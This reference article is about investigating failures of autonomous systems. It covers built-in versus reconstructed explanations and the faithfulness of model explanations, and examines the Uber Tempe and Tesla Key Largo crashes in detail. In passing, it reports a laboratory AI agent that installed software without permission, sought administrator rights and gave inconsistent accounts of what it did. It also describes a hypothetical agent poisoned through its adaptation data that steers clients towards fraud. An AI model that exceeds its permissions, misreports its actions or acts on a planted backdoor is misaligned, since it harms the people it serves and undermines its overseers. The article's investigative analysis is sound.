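# Explaining Failures of Autonomous Systems: Explanations Built In Beforehand and Explanations Reconstructed Afterwards

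## What counts as an explanation of a failure, and when it is made

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for a time without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless cars, care robots, delivery drones and AI agents that run commands on a company's computers. When such a system fails and someone gets hurt or loses money, investigators have to explain the failure. Some of the material they use comes from features that designers planned before the system went into service, such as a crash recorder. They reconstruct the rest afterwards from logs, wreckage, simulations and interviews.

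Accident investigators in aviation, rail and healthcare organise their work around three questions: what happened, why it happened, and what would prevent a repeat. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) applies these questions to robots, using an invented case. Rose, an elderly woman in a sensor-equipped flat, climbs on a chair to reach a high cupboard, slips, and lies on the kitchen floor until a neighbour finds her. Her care robot should have raised the alarm but did not. The robot's log for the preceding 24 hours records repeated losses of connection to the hub linking the flat's sensors, including at the time of the fall. It also contains faulty camera and navigation data and several spoken requests for help with the connection, but no entry for the fall itself.

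That is a decent answer to "what happened", at least inside the robot, but the "why" comes from other sources. A cleaner mentions in an interview that she wipes the robot with disinfectant, as the retirement complex requires, and the investigators conclude that this has almost certainly damaged its sensors. Rose most likely did not understand what the robot was asking her for. She had also forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but wearing it would not have helped because it sent its signal through the same hub.

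The remark about the bracelet is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some condition had been different. The investigators rely on such claims when they use why-because analysis, a method that the safety researcher Peter Ladkin and colleagues developed. They draw a graph of events and check each link by asking whether the later event would have occurred without the earlier one.

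Preventing future accidents can require fixing faults that did not change the outcome of this one. With undamaged sensors, the robot would still have failed to raise the alarm because its link to the hub was down, so on a simple counterfactual test the disinfectant made no difference to this accident. The investigators still recommend that the cleaner stop using it, and they also recommend a backup connection over the mobile network and fault alerts that go to an engineer instead of to Rose. Stopping the disinfectant is sensible because the link may be working at the next fall.

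### The parts of an explanation, and its timing

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compare several earlier definitions of "explanation" and combine them. They define an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to somebody's understanding of some matter, in a given context and for a given goal. It involves a thing to explain (the explanandum), someone or something that explains it, and a person who receives the explanation. In their running example, Bob orders a coffee from a smart coffee machine several times, gets nothing and gives up. Later an app on his phone notifies him that the order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself. The app is the explainer and the machine is the thing explained, so the two can be different systems.

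Which facts belong in an explanation depends on its goal. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes between reproducing a failure in a test and avoiding it, both of which an engineer may want to do. Reproducing the robot's silence requires a set of conditions that is sufficient to cause it, while repairing the robot requires knowing which conditions have to change. Rose's family wants something else, and probably has no use for either list of conditions.

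Leue and colleagues end by tightening their definition so that only "provably correct" information counts. This suits a coffee machine whose explanations come from a verified model of the machine, though Leue and colleagues concede that models of the surroundings are always idealised. The tighter definition is too strict for accidents, because investigations produce findings that nobody can prove, such as that disinfectant "almost certainly" ruined a sensor. The looser definition works better here, and correctness can be checked separately.

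Timing causes more confusion, because the literature uses "ante-hoc" (roughly, "before the fact") in two senses. Leue and colleagues use it to describe when someone receives the explanation. If the explanation comes at time t<sub>E</sub> and the event at time t<sub>X</sub>, it is ante-hoc when t<sub>E</sub> < t<sub>X</sub> and post-hoc when t<sub>E</sub> > t<sub>X</sub>. A car that announces a detour before taking it gives an ante-hoc explanation. Elsewhere the word describes when engineers created the means of explaining. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls a driving system ante-hoc if a single pass of computation yields both the action and a sentence giving the reason for it, even though that sentence arrives during the event.

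Bob's coffee app is therefore ante-hoc in one sense, because the manufacturer built the notification in beforehand, and post-hoc in the other, because Bob read it after the order had failed. The same is true of crash recorders. The terms "built-in" and "reconstructed" avoid this ambiguity. A built-in explanation is information about why a system acts as it does that comes from something designed into the system before deployment, no matter when anyone reads it. A reconstructed explanation is an account of a failure that someone works out afterwards.

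### Six classes of explanation

Each of the two kinds divides into three classes, by method. The grouping is this reference's own, and its borders are not sharp.

The simplest built-in device keeps a record, meaning data that a system stores while it runs. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard for a device that records a robot's sensor readings, motor commands and control decisions. A record is evidence for an explanation, but Rose's case shows that it is not yet an explanation.

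A designer can go further and have the system store its reasons, or build it so that people can read the reasons off its workings. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are an old example. These programs hold explicit lists of beliefs and goals, and use them to choose actions. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) includes a search-and-rescue drone that flies towards a charging station. The full explanation lists the drone's low battery, its goal of supporting rescue operations, its distance from the station and the absence of new requests. A shorter explanation, which covers only why the drone moved instead of charging, is that it had not yet reached the station. For a program of this type, the explanation can list the same conditions that the program tested, whereas a neural network has no such list to copy from.

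A hazard model is an analysis, made before deployment, of what could go wrong and how. It is usually a document rather than a device, but it belongs with the built-in material because it records in advance what the designers expected. Winfield and colleagues describe risk assessment at design time as the "opposite face" of accident investigation. The British standard BS 8611 lists 20 ethical hazards for designers to consider, including deception and loss of trust, and Winfield and colleagues would add the lack of data logs. A hazard model can only contain what somebody foresaw, but one for Rose's robot might have contained the line "hub connection lost, fall detection unavailable", and an investigator with that line would have known where to look first.

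Investigators who reconstruct an explanation after a failure most commonly infer it from records. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident in which a volunteer played a warehouse worker who collapses while lifting boxes in a powered suit. Every reading in the suit's log dropped to zero at that moment, and the volunteer investigators correctly inferred a loss of power, which the organisers had cut on purpose. The investigators had little confidence in their answer about whether the worker had shoved a colleague in an earlier scuffle. The log contained no arm movements at the time, but a fault had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the recorder.

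Investigators can also rerun the failure under changed conditions, usually in simulation, to see which changes prevent it. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) do this with a simulated self-driving car, using a formal theory of what it means for one event to cause another.

The last method is to question the system, which has become practical only with language models. The risk is that the system's explanation can depend on how it is questioned, as Cuadros and Maiga (2026) show with a real incident in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*. An AI agent in a university laboratory had installed software without permission and tried to obtain administrator rights. Without being questioned, the agent reported a technical failure caused by a missing component. In a later structured interview, the same model described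 the same events as a breach of policy, although only the questioning had changed. Cuadros and Maiga built their timeline from the logs and treated the interview as self-report.

A sentence beginning "I did this because" can thus be either kind of explanation. If the system stored it when acting, as a designer intended, it is built-in. If the system composes it the next day in reply to an investigator, it is reconstructed, like a witness's account.

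### Faithfulness

Whether to believe such a sentence depends on whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports the factors that produced the action. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it convinces the reader, without being faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) takes this distinction from a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg and notes that every measure of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on assumptions, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly.

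People are also poor at explaining their own decisions. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) recalls experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found in 1977 that healthy subjects sincerely gave sensible reasons for their choices that had nothing to do with how they had chosen. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives further reasons to doubt the explanations of language models. A model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate view of its own internals, and the request for an explanation may alter the decision.

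A check on faithfulness must therefore be one that an explanation can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this its first condition and cites a well-known negative result about software that highlights the parts of an image a network supposedly relied on. Some of these methods produce the same highlights after researchers scramble the network's weights, so the highlights do not show the network's reasoning. The paper also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, as investigators should.

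One way to measure the degree is to ask whether the explanation helps anyone predict what the system does next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 language models short case descriptions (a patient who may have heart disease, an employee who may quit) and collected each model's answer and its explanation. Other models then had to predict its answer to a slightly altered case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

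gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors get 70 per cent right unaided and 79 per cent right with the explanation, the gain is 9 of the remaining 30 percentage points, or 30 per cent. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped predictors more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for it. This is evidence against the view that a model has no more information about itself than an outsider has.

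A good average is of limited use, though, to someone investigating a single accident. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the altered case wrong. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it swerved. The first explanation was reasonable, but nothing in it would have led a reader to expect this.

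Candour also doesn't help to tell good explanations from bad ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to guess writers' ages, told them the real ages, and then asked them to explain their reasoning. The model that described its own bias most fluently was also the one whose guesses were most affected by it.

### Safety investigation and litigation

The purpose of an explanation depends on who asks for it. After a serious accident, safety investigators want to prevent another one, while litigants want to establish who must pay or who broke the law. In Rose's case, a court would want to know whether the manufacturer, the retirement complex or Rose was at fault. The recommendation to fit a backup connection doesn't depend on which of them it was.

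Many legal systems keep these inquiries apart, mainly so that the people who know most will talk. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates major transport accidents and issues a finding of probable cause, its formal conclusion about why the accident happened. The NTSB's investigation procedures (2021) describe this work as fact-finding with no adverse parties, not meant to determine liability or blame. The board can invite a manufacturer to contribute technical staff, but it does not let lawyers, or anyone who represents claimants or insurers, represent a party. To get the manufacturer's expertise, the system accepts that the company that built the machine may take part in the investigation while the injured person's lawyer may not.

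The U.S. Code completes the separation by barring any part of a board report from evidence in a civil action for damages. Federal regulations distinguish the investigators' factual report from the board's report, which includes the probable cause, but litigants dispute which material belongs in which. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, a federal court in Washington State struck both a board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that drew on it, despite the objection that factual information is admissible.

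Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes a similar division for self-driving vehicles. Inspectors are to find out what caused an incident, not who was to blame, although the official text marks the section on their purpose as prospective, meaning not yet in force. An inspector's report may contain findings from which a reader could infer blame, as long as it expresses no opinion about blame. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) supports no-blame investigation but wants the factual findings to be usable in civil claims, which is understandable because an injured passenger has few other ways of learning what the software did.

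### What the investigator can reach

The quality of an explanation also depends on what the investigator can examine. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. An investigator with white-box access can examine the system's internals, which for an AI model are the trained weights, the training data and the process that produced them. Grey-box access covers the logs, instructions and other records of the system in use, but not the model itself. With black-box access, the investigator sees only the system's inputs and outputs.

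They illustrate the levels with a hypothetical incident. A financial advisory firm deploys an AI agent built on another company's model. The agent can look up documents in a store, consult customers' histories and execute transactions, subject to automatic policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers a transaction nobody authorised. Three parties investigate what happened. Someone may have planted bad examples in the data used to adapt the model, a false document in the store, or hidden instructions in a text the agent read. The cause could also be a model update or a weakness in how transactions are authorised.

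| Investigator | Access | Evidence in hand | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory firm | Grey-box | Logs, prompts, customer histories, document store, records of the agent's actions and of policy checks | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour; the recorded policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Model provider | White-box | Model weights, adaptation data, training configuration | The steering traces back to poisoned examples in the adaptation data | High |
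| Regulator | Black-box | Transcripts and reported version numbers | A stand-in model shows systematic harmful behaviour; the fault could lie in the model or in its inputs | Low |

The regulator is in a worse position than the table indicates, because the provider has already updated the model by the time the regulator investigates. The regulator can no longer test the system that did the harm. It has to work with an imitation and cannot verify how closely it matches the original.

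The example is an illustration, not a test, so its confidence levels reflect how Dehghantanha and Homayoun set it up. They warn that even white-box techniques, such as tracing a behaviour to particular training examples, give indications and not automatic proof. The provider's finding, the most confident of all, also seems to call for caution because the provider trained the model itself, so the party with the most access is not independent. The poisoned examples explain the steering but not, on their own, the unauthorised transaction. If the policy checks ran as configured and the transaction still went through, someone needs to examine how the firm configured them, starting with the firm's grey-box records.

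Those records may not exist. Some kinds of AI evidence last much longer than others, and the full text the model was using when it recommended the fraudulent product is usually lost once the request ends, unless the firm had arranged beforehand to log it.

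## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, explained from engineering logs

Investigators of the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 had nearly every record they could ask for. At 9:58 that evening, a Volvo XC90 SUV driving itself on a test run for the ride-hailing company Uber hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. She died at the scene. The Arizona broadcaster AZPM described hers as the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle in *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash*.

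Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the Volvo with an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. Uber's system was still in development and worked only on routes the company had mapped beforehand. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came out twenty months after the crash, with a public docket of the factual reports behind it. Investigators worked in groups, one for each subject, and the companies took part. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which covers the software, lists three members of the automation group: an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a technical adviser from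 Volvo. Uber first gave the NTSB a summary of the data. When investigators asked for more, Uber supplied a playback of the sensor readings and the car's motion, which they used to build their timeline.

The Volvo's factory-fitted modules also recorded the seconds around the impact, and their record agreed with Uber's data on how the car moved. But it did not show that the car had detected Herzberg. To find out how the software had classified her, the NTSB had to rely on data from Uber, the company it was investigating, though that data was unfavorable to Uber.

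### The last six seconds in the logs

The ADS monitored the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects. It gave each object it detected a label (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle, or "other" for an unknown object) and predicted the object's path. The log preserved both. These are the main entries for Herzberg:

| Seconds to impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
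|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary, out of the car's way | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, out of the car's way | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
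| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, out of the car's way | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way | Registers an emergency; holds off braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way | Sounds an alert; plans a gradual slowdown |

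Throughout this time, Herzberg was walking across the road from the car's left to its right. Until a second and a half before impact, the software predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel up the next lane with the traffic. In both cases, the car would have driven past her.

The log shows the labels and the predictions changing together, but an investigator needs the design rules to see why. The software inferred an object's goal from its label. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It then predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it). Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the history and treated the object as new.

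This rule accounts for the pattern in the table. At 4.2 seconds the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle with no past positions, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds it had a short history and a vehicle's goal, and it predicted that she would travel along the lane. Then the label changed and the history started over. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software assumed that it was stationary. The software kept discarding Herzberg's steady sideways movement, which was the best evidence of where she was going.

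The correct label would have only partly solved the problem. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their movement as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

The reconstruction is weakest in explaining why the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. In its factual chapter, the NTSB attributes the failure to the absence of a crosswalk, since the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. In its analysis, it treats jaywalking as a problem for path prediction and attributes the wrong labels to the general difficulty of identifying objects. The second explanation fits the design better, because the software could apply a rule about pedestrians away from crosswalks only if it could recognise them there. Neither explanation identifies what in the sensor data led the software to classify Herzberg as a vehicle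 at one moment and a bicycle at another.

### Why the car did not brake

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software located the pedestrian partly in the car's lane, classified her as a stationary object, and planned to steer round her. Three-tenths of a second later, it had reclassified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. The steering plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

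Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as any case where avoiding a collision required the car to brake harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or to exceed 5 m/s³ of jerk, the rate at which braking changes. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path. The safety driver could take over during that second, but nothing alerted her that it had begun. Uber told the NTSB that it had feared false alarms, which would have made the car manoeuvre violently for no reason.

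When the one-second period ended, another rule applied. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car would brake up to those limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact. With 0.2 seconds left, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision with Herzberg, so the second part of the rule applied.

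Removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and the car had 1.2 seconds before impact. The rule against braking to soften an impact would also still have applied. After the crash, Uber dropped both the delay and the rule and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which shortens the build-up to about a third of a second.

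The speeds in the log can be misread in a similar way. The car slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 mph before the alert sounded because the software had planned, 3.6 seconds before impact, to slow for a right turn at the next junction. This slowing could be mistaken for a late reaction to Herzberg. It is unclear whether the gradual slowdown for Herzberg ever began, because a short communication delay made the order of events uncertain. The driver took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

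### What the safety driver was looking at

Because the design left emergencies to the driver, investigators also had to establish why she had not acted. She told them she had been attending to the tablet that drivers used to communicate with the ADS. She said her own phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had used neither until she called 911. The NTSB was still gathering the phone data when it issued its preliminary report in May 2018, so it could do little more than repeat her account.

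By the final report, other evidence had contradicted her. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes and that it had displayed nothing requiring her input, so she was not using it, though she could still have been looking at it. Video from a camera facing the driver's seat gave evidence of where she was looking. It showed that before the drive she took a phone out of a backpack and placed it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet and out of the camera's view. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards that spot 34 per cent of the time, and she did so 23 times in the last three minutes. The last glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds.

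The camera could not show what was on the phone, so police obtained records from the companies whose video apps she had installed. One account in her name had streamed a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The streaming data do not show where she was looking, and no single record establishes that she was watching the show, but together the records make a strong case. Her interview was the least reliable of the four sources.

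Investigators then asked whether an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. The street was much brighter than it looks in the forward-facing camera's video, which suggests the crash was unavoidable because Herzberg emerges from the dark only about two seconds before impact. Four nights later, the police placed an officer with a bicycle on Herzberg's likely path, and a second officer, driving the same car, reported seeing the first from 637 feet away. This test overstates how early a driver would have noticed Herzberg, since the second officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. The NTSB, more cautiously, noted that the car had been rounding a curve, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

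### Rerunning the crash with Volvo's brakes

The XC90 came from the factory with City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver of a collision ahead, and brake automatically if the driver did nothing. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the ADS was driving, so investigators wanted to know what it would have done if it had been on.

Volvo's engineers simulated the crash with City Safety active, using the car's known position and speed and 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, with speeds and angles based on the forward-facing video. In the simulation, City Safety recognised at 50 metres that she was on a collision path, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. Assuming that the driver did nothing, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 variations, sometimes without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three,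 it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo's results call for caution because the company was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at constant speed. The NTSB puts the top speed for the pedestrian function at 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of the approach. It also says City Safety could cut a car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. A drop from about 44 mph to under 10 exceeds both limits, and the NTSB does not reconcile the figures.

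Independent tests partly supported the simulation. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, sent a standard 2017 XC90 at the crash speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably. The European car-safety programme Euro NCAP had found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. The NTSB concluded that City Safety "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

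The car in Volvo's simulation also differed from the one in Tempe, because it was an ordinary XC90 with no ADS. Uber could not simply have left City Safety on, because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brake module could not choose between commands from two systems. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system should take priority, so City Safety stayed on.

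Uber itself ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. The result shows that the sensors did not make the failure inevitable, but it comes from Uber, which wrote the new version knowing about the crash. The new version also contained many changes, so the rerun cannot show which of them mattered. Formal counterfactual methods are designed to separate the effects of such changes.

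### From the software to the company

By this stage investigators could account for nearly everything the car had done. It lost track of Herzberg because it discarded her past positions, and its rules for emergencies kept it from braking. These findings did not explain why Uber had put a car with those rules on a public road at night and relied on one person to compensate for them.

Investigators could not answer that question from the logs, which recorded what the system did but not why it was designed that way. The evidence came from interviews and company documents, much of it in the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver. It told the NTSB that the tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person and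 that the change let it run more cars.

Uber's reason for each decision sounds sensible by itself. Suppressing the brakes prevented false alarms, switching off City Safety avoided interference, and the tablet made the second person seem unnecessary. Each decision also removed a safeguard, until almost everything depended on one driver's attention. Someone should have been tracking the combined effect, but Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no operational safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, handled the safety manager's duties in addition to the regular job.

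Jaywalking was a familiar hazard at Uber. The company's training course used motorised dummies on a closed track to prepare drivers for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times. Yet the company's software had no way to account for jaywalking. The NTSB found that Uber had not managed this foreseeable risk, but it does not report who decided to leave jaywalking out of the software, or why.

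Supervision had similar gaps. Uber banned hand-held phones in its test cars, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine. Yet managers seldom checked the video from the cars, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed this driver's recordings, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Investigators used such footage to measure her glances to a tenth of a second, and Uber could have used it to spot a problem months earlier.

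Her lapse was also predictable. She had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times with the ADS driving, and research has found that people monitor a machine less carefully the less often it fails. Psychologists call this automation complacency, and the NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of it.

Even so, the NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all arising from an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

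The commentary site Visual Expert calls it surprising that the NTSB accepted the evidence on complacency but still faulted the driver. The objection is strong, since the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the actions of both the car and the driver were "symptoms of a deeper problem" (SiliconANGLE, 2019). Vice chairman Bruce Landsberg also called Uber's managers complacent for removing the second person from the car because the tests were going well.

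The driver, however, knew the rule about phones, and on her previous lap she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Complacency explains why attention drifts, but hardly why someone starts a television show a few minutes before the car enters public roads. It is reasonable to call her conduct a cause, but harder to justify calling it *the* cause. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but Volvo's evidence suggests that the factory brakes might have done so too. A counterfactual test therefore identifies both her inattention and the inactive factory brakes as causes, and gives no reason to rank one above the other.

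As an explanation, "inadequate safety culture" can become just another name for the lapses it is supposed to explain. The NTSB had some evidence for it from outside the chain of events that led to the crash. Uber's policy required a drug test after a crash, but a supervisor who reached the scene straight away never asked the driver to take one. The NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor, and the missing test did not contribute to Herzberg's death. However, the omission shows that Uber also neglected safety rules unrelated to phones or software, as one would expect if the problem lay with the organisation. Systemic accident analysis starts with the organisation and looks for causes in how it controls hazards.

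The recommendations also focus on organisations. The NTSB issued six: two to the federal road-safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. The first five would require developers to submit safety plans before testing, and officials to evaluate them. In the sixth, the NTSB asked Uber to finish building a formal system for managing safety risks. The NTSB closed that recommendation in April 2024, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. By then, another developer had acquired Uber's self-driving division.

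## The 2019 Tesla crash in Key Largo and the record that was missing for years

The investigators in Tempe needed Uber's data to work out what the software had done, and Uber supplied it. Thirteen months later, after a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, similar data reached Tesla within minutes. The victims' families got it more than five years later, and only because experts they had hired recovered it from the car's computer.

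On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot, Tesla's set of driver-assistance features, steers the car within its lane and controls its speed. It is not an ADS, because the driver has to watch the road the whole time. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

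According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee, the driver, told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and had not been looking. His part in the crash was therefore clear without a recorder. The families wanted to know what the car had detected ahead of it and why it had not stopped.

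### What the car recorded and where it went

As in Tempe, an ordinary event data recorder (EDR) could not have shown what the car detected, since it keeps no camera images and no list of identified objects. It stores a few seconds of figures around a crash, typically speed, braking, accelerator position, seat-belt use and the timing of the airbags. An investigator could learn from these that the car was doing 62 mph and that the driver had not braked.

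McGee's car also made a much fuller record, which Tesla calls a snapshot. It contained video, the EDR's data and messages from the CAN bus, the internal network that connects a car's components. This list comes from Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, a partisan account that quotes the trial transcripts. Tesla can use a snapshot to produce an "augmented video", which is meant to show what the car's systems were detecting, processing and commanding before a crash. Such a video comes close to a built-in explanation, though normally only Tesla can make one.

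The same court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how a snapshot is sent and stored. The car's computer gathers the data into a single file, compresses it and sends it to Tesla over the air. Tesla's system indexes the file by the Autopilot computer's serial identity, unpacks it and spreads the contents across its servers, where a second index lists them by trip. Anyone at Tesla can search for the data from a particular crash under either identifier.

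According to Electrek, the car sent its file to Tesla within about three minutes of the crash. Once Tesla's server acknowledged receipt, the car "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking removes a file's entry from the directory and frees the space for reuse, but the contents stay on the chip until something overwrites them. Computers with limited storage do this routinely. Tesla then held the only copy that anyone could open in the usual way, and further use of the car's computer could overwrite the other one.

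### The search for the snapshot

The police were the first to ask Tesla for information. Corporal David Riso, who was investigating the death for the Florida Highway Patrol, contacted the company in May 2019. According to testimony quoted by Electrek, he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena, and the lawyer said that a letter would do and told him what to put in it. Riso wrote the letter as instructed and received call logs from the car's entertainment system and a copy of the owner's manual.

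In June Riso removed the touchscreen computer and the Autopilot computer from the car and took them to a Tesla service centre. A technician who had never extracted data from an Autopilot computer connected them to another Model S and reported that the data was corrupted. He later swore that he had not powered up the Autopilot computer that day, but Alan Moore, an accident-reconstruction engineer working for the families, found evidence that somebody had. This matters because a running computer can overwrite an unlinked file. Riso completed his homicide report without the snapshot. The court's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine* gives the completion date as 28 August 2020.

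Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla in April 2021, and Angulo sued the following year. From May 2023 they asked for the crash data and an augmented video. According to the court's sanctions order, Tesla produced footage from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs. It said it had looked for a snapshot under both identifiers, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent one. It could not check the car's computers because it understood that the police still had them. At a hearing in March 2024, a magistrate judge told Tesla to hand over any augmented video and further logs that existed. In May, Tesla said it had no more log data to produce.

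The families obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol in August 2024, and the two sides inspected them together on 30 October. Tesla extracted some more log data but no snapshot. The families' experts worked from a bit-for-bit copy of the Autopilot computer's memory, which includes the space that the computer treats as empty. They recovered the entire snapshot and evidence that the car had transmitted it to Tesla after the crash. Electrek reports that they also found the file's name, its location on Tesla's server and its checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that can be used to check whether two copies match.

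Tesla then found the file on its own servers. The families' lawyer, Todd Poses, confirmed to Tollefson (2025) that he had hired an anonymous hacker to help with the recovery (*Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case*). Tesla described the experts' methods as "unconventional and untested". Evidence extracted by an unnamed person using an untested method would normally lead to a dispute over whether it was genuine, but here both sides could compare it with Tesla's copy.

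The recovery also took some luck, because the police had kept the computers for five years. Most wrecked cars go to an insurer. Mike Nelson, a lawyer who works with Tesla crash data but was not involved in this case, has seen insurers sell the wreck and the parts end up "strewn all over North America", according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who was also not involved, said that outsiders can extract data from a memory card inside a Tesla, but that the proprietary format makes this "super painful". A family that couldn't pay for experts, or whose car had already been sold for parts, would have had to accept Tesla's answer.

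### What the car had detected

By the summer of 2025 the two sides agreed on much of what the car had done. It had detected the stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. It gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes, although its collision warning and automatic emergency braking could both work at speeds up to 90 mph. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut off with a visual alert but no explanation.

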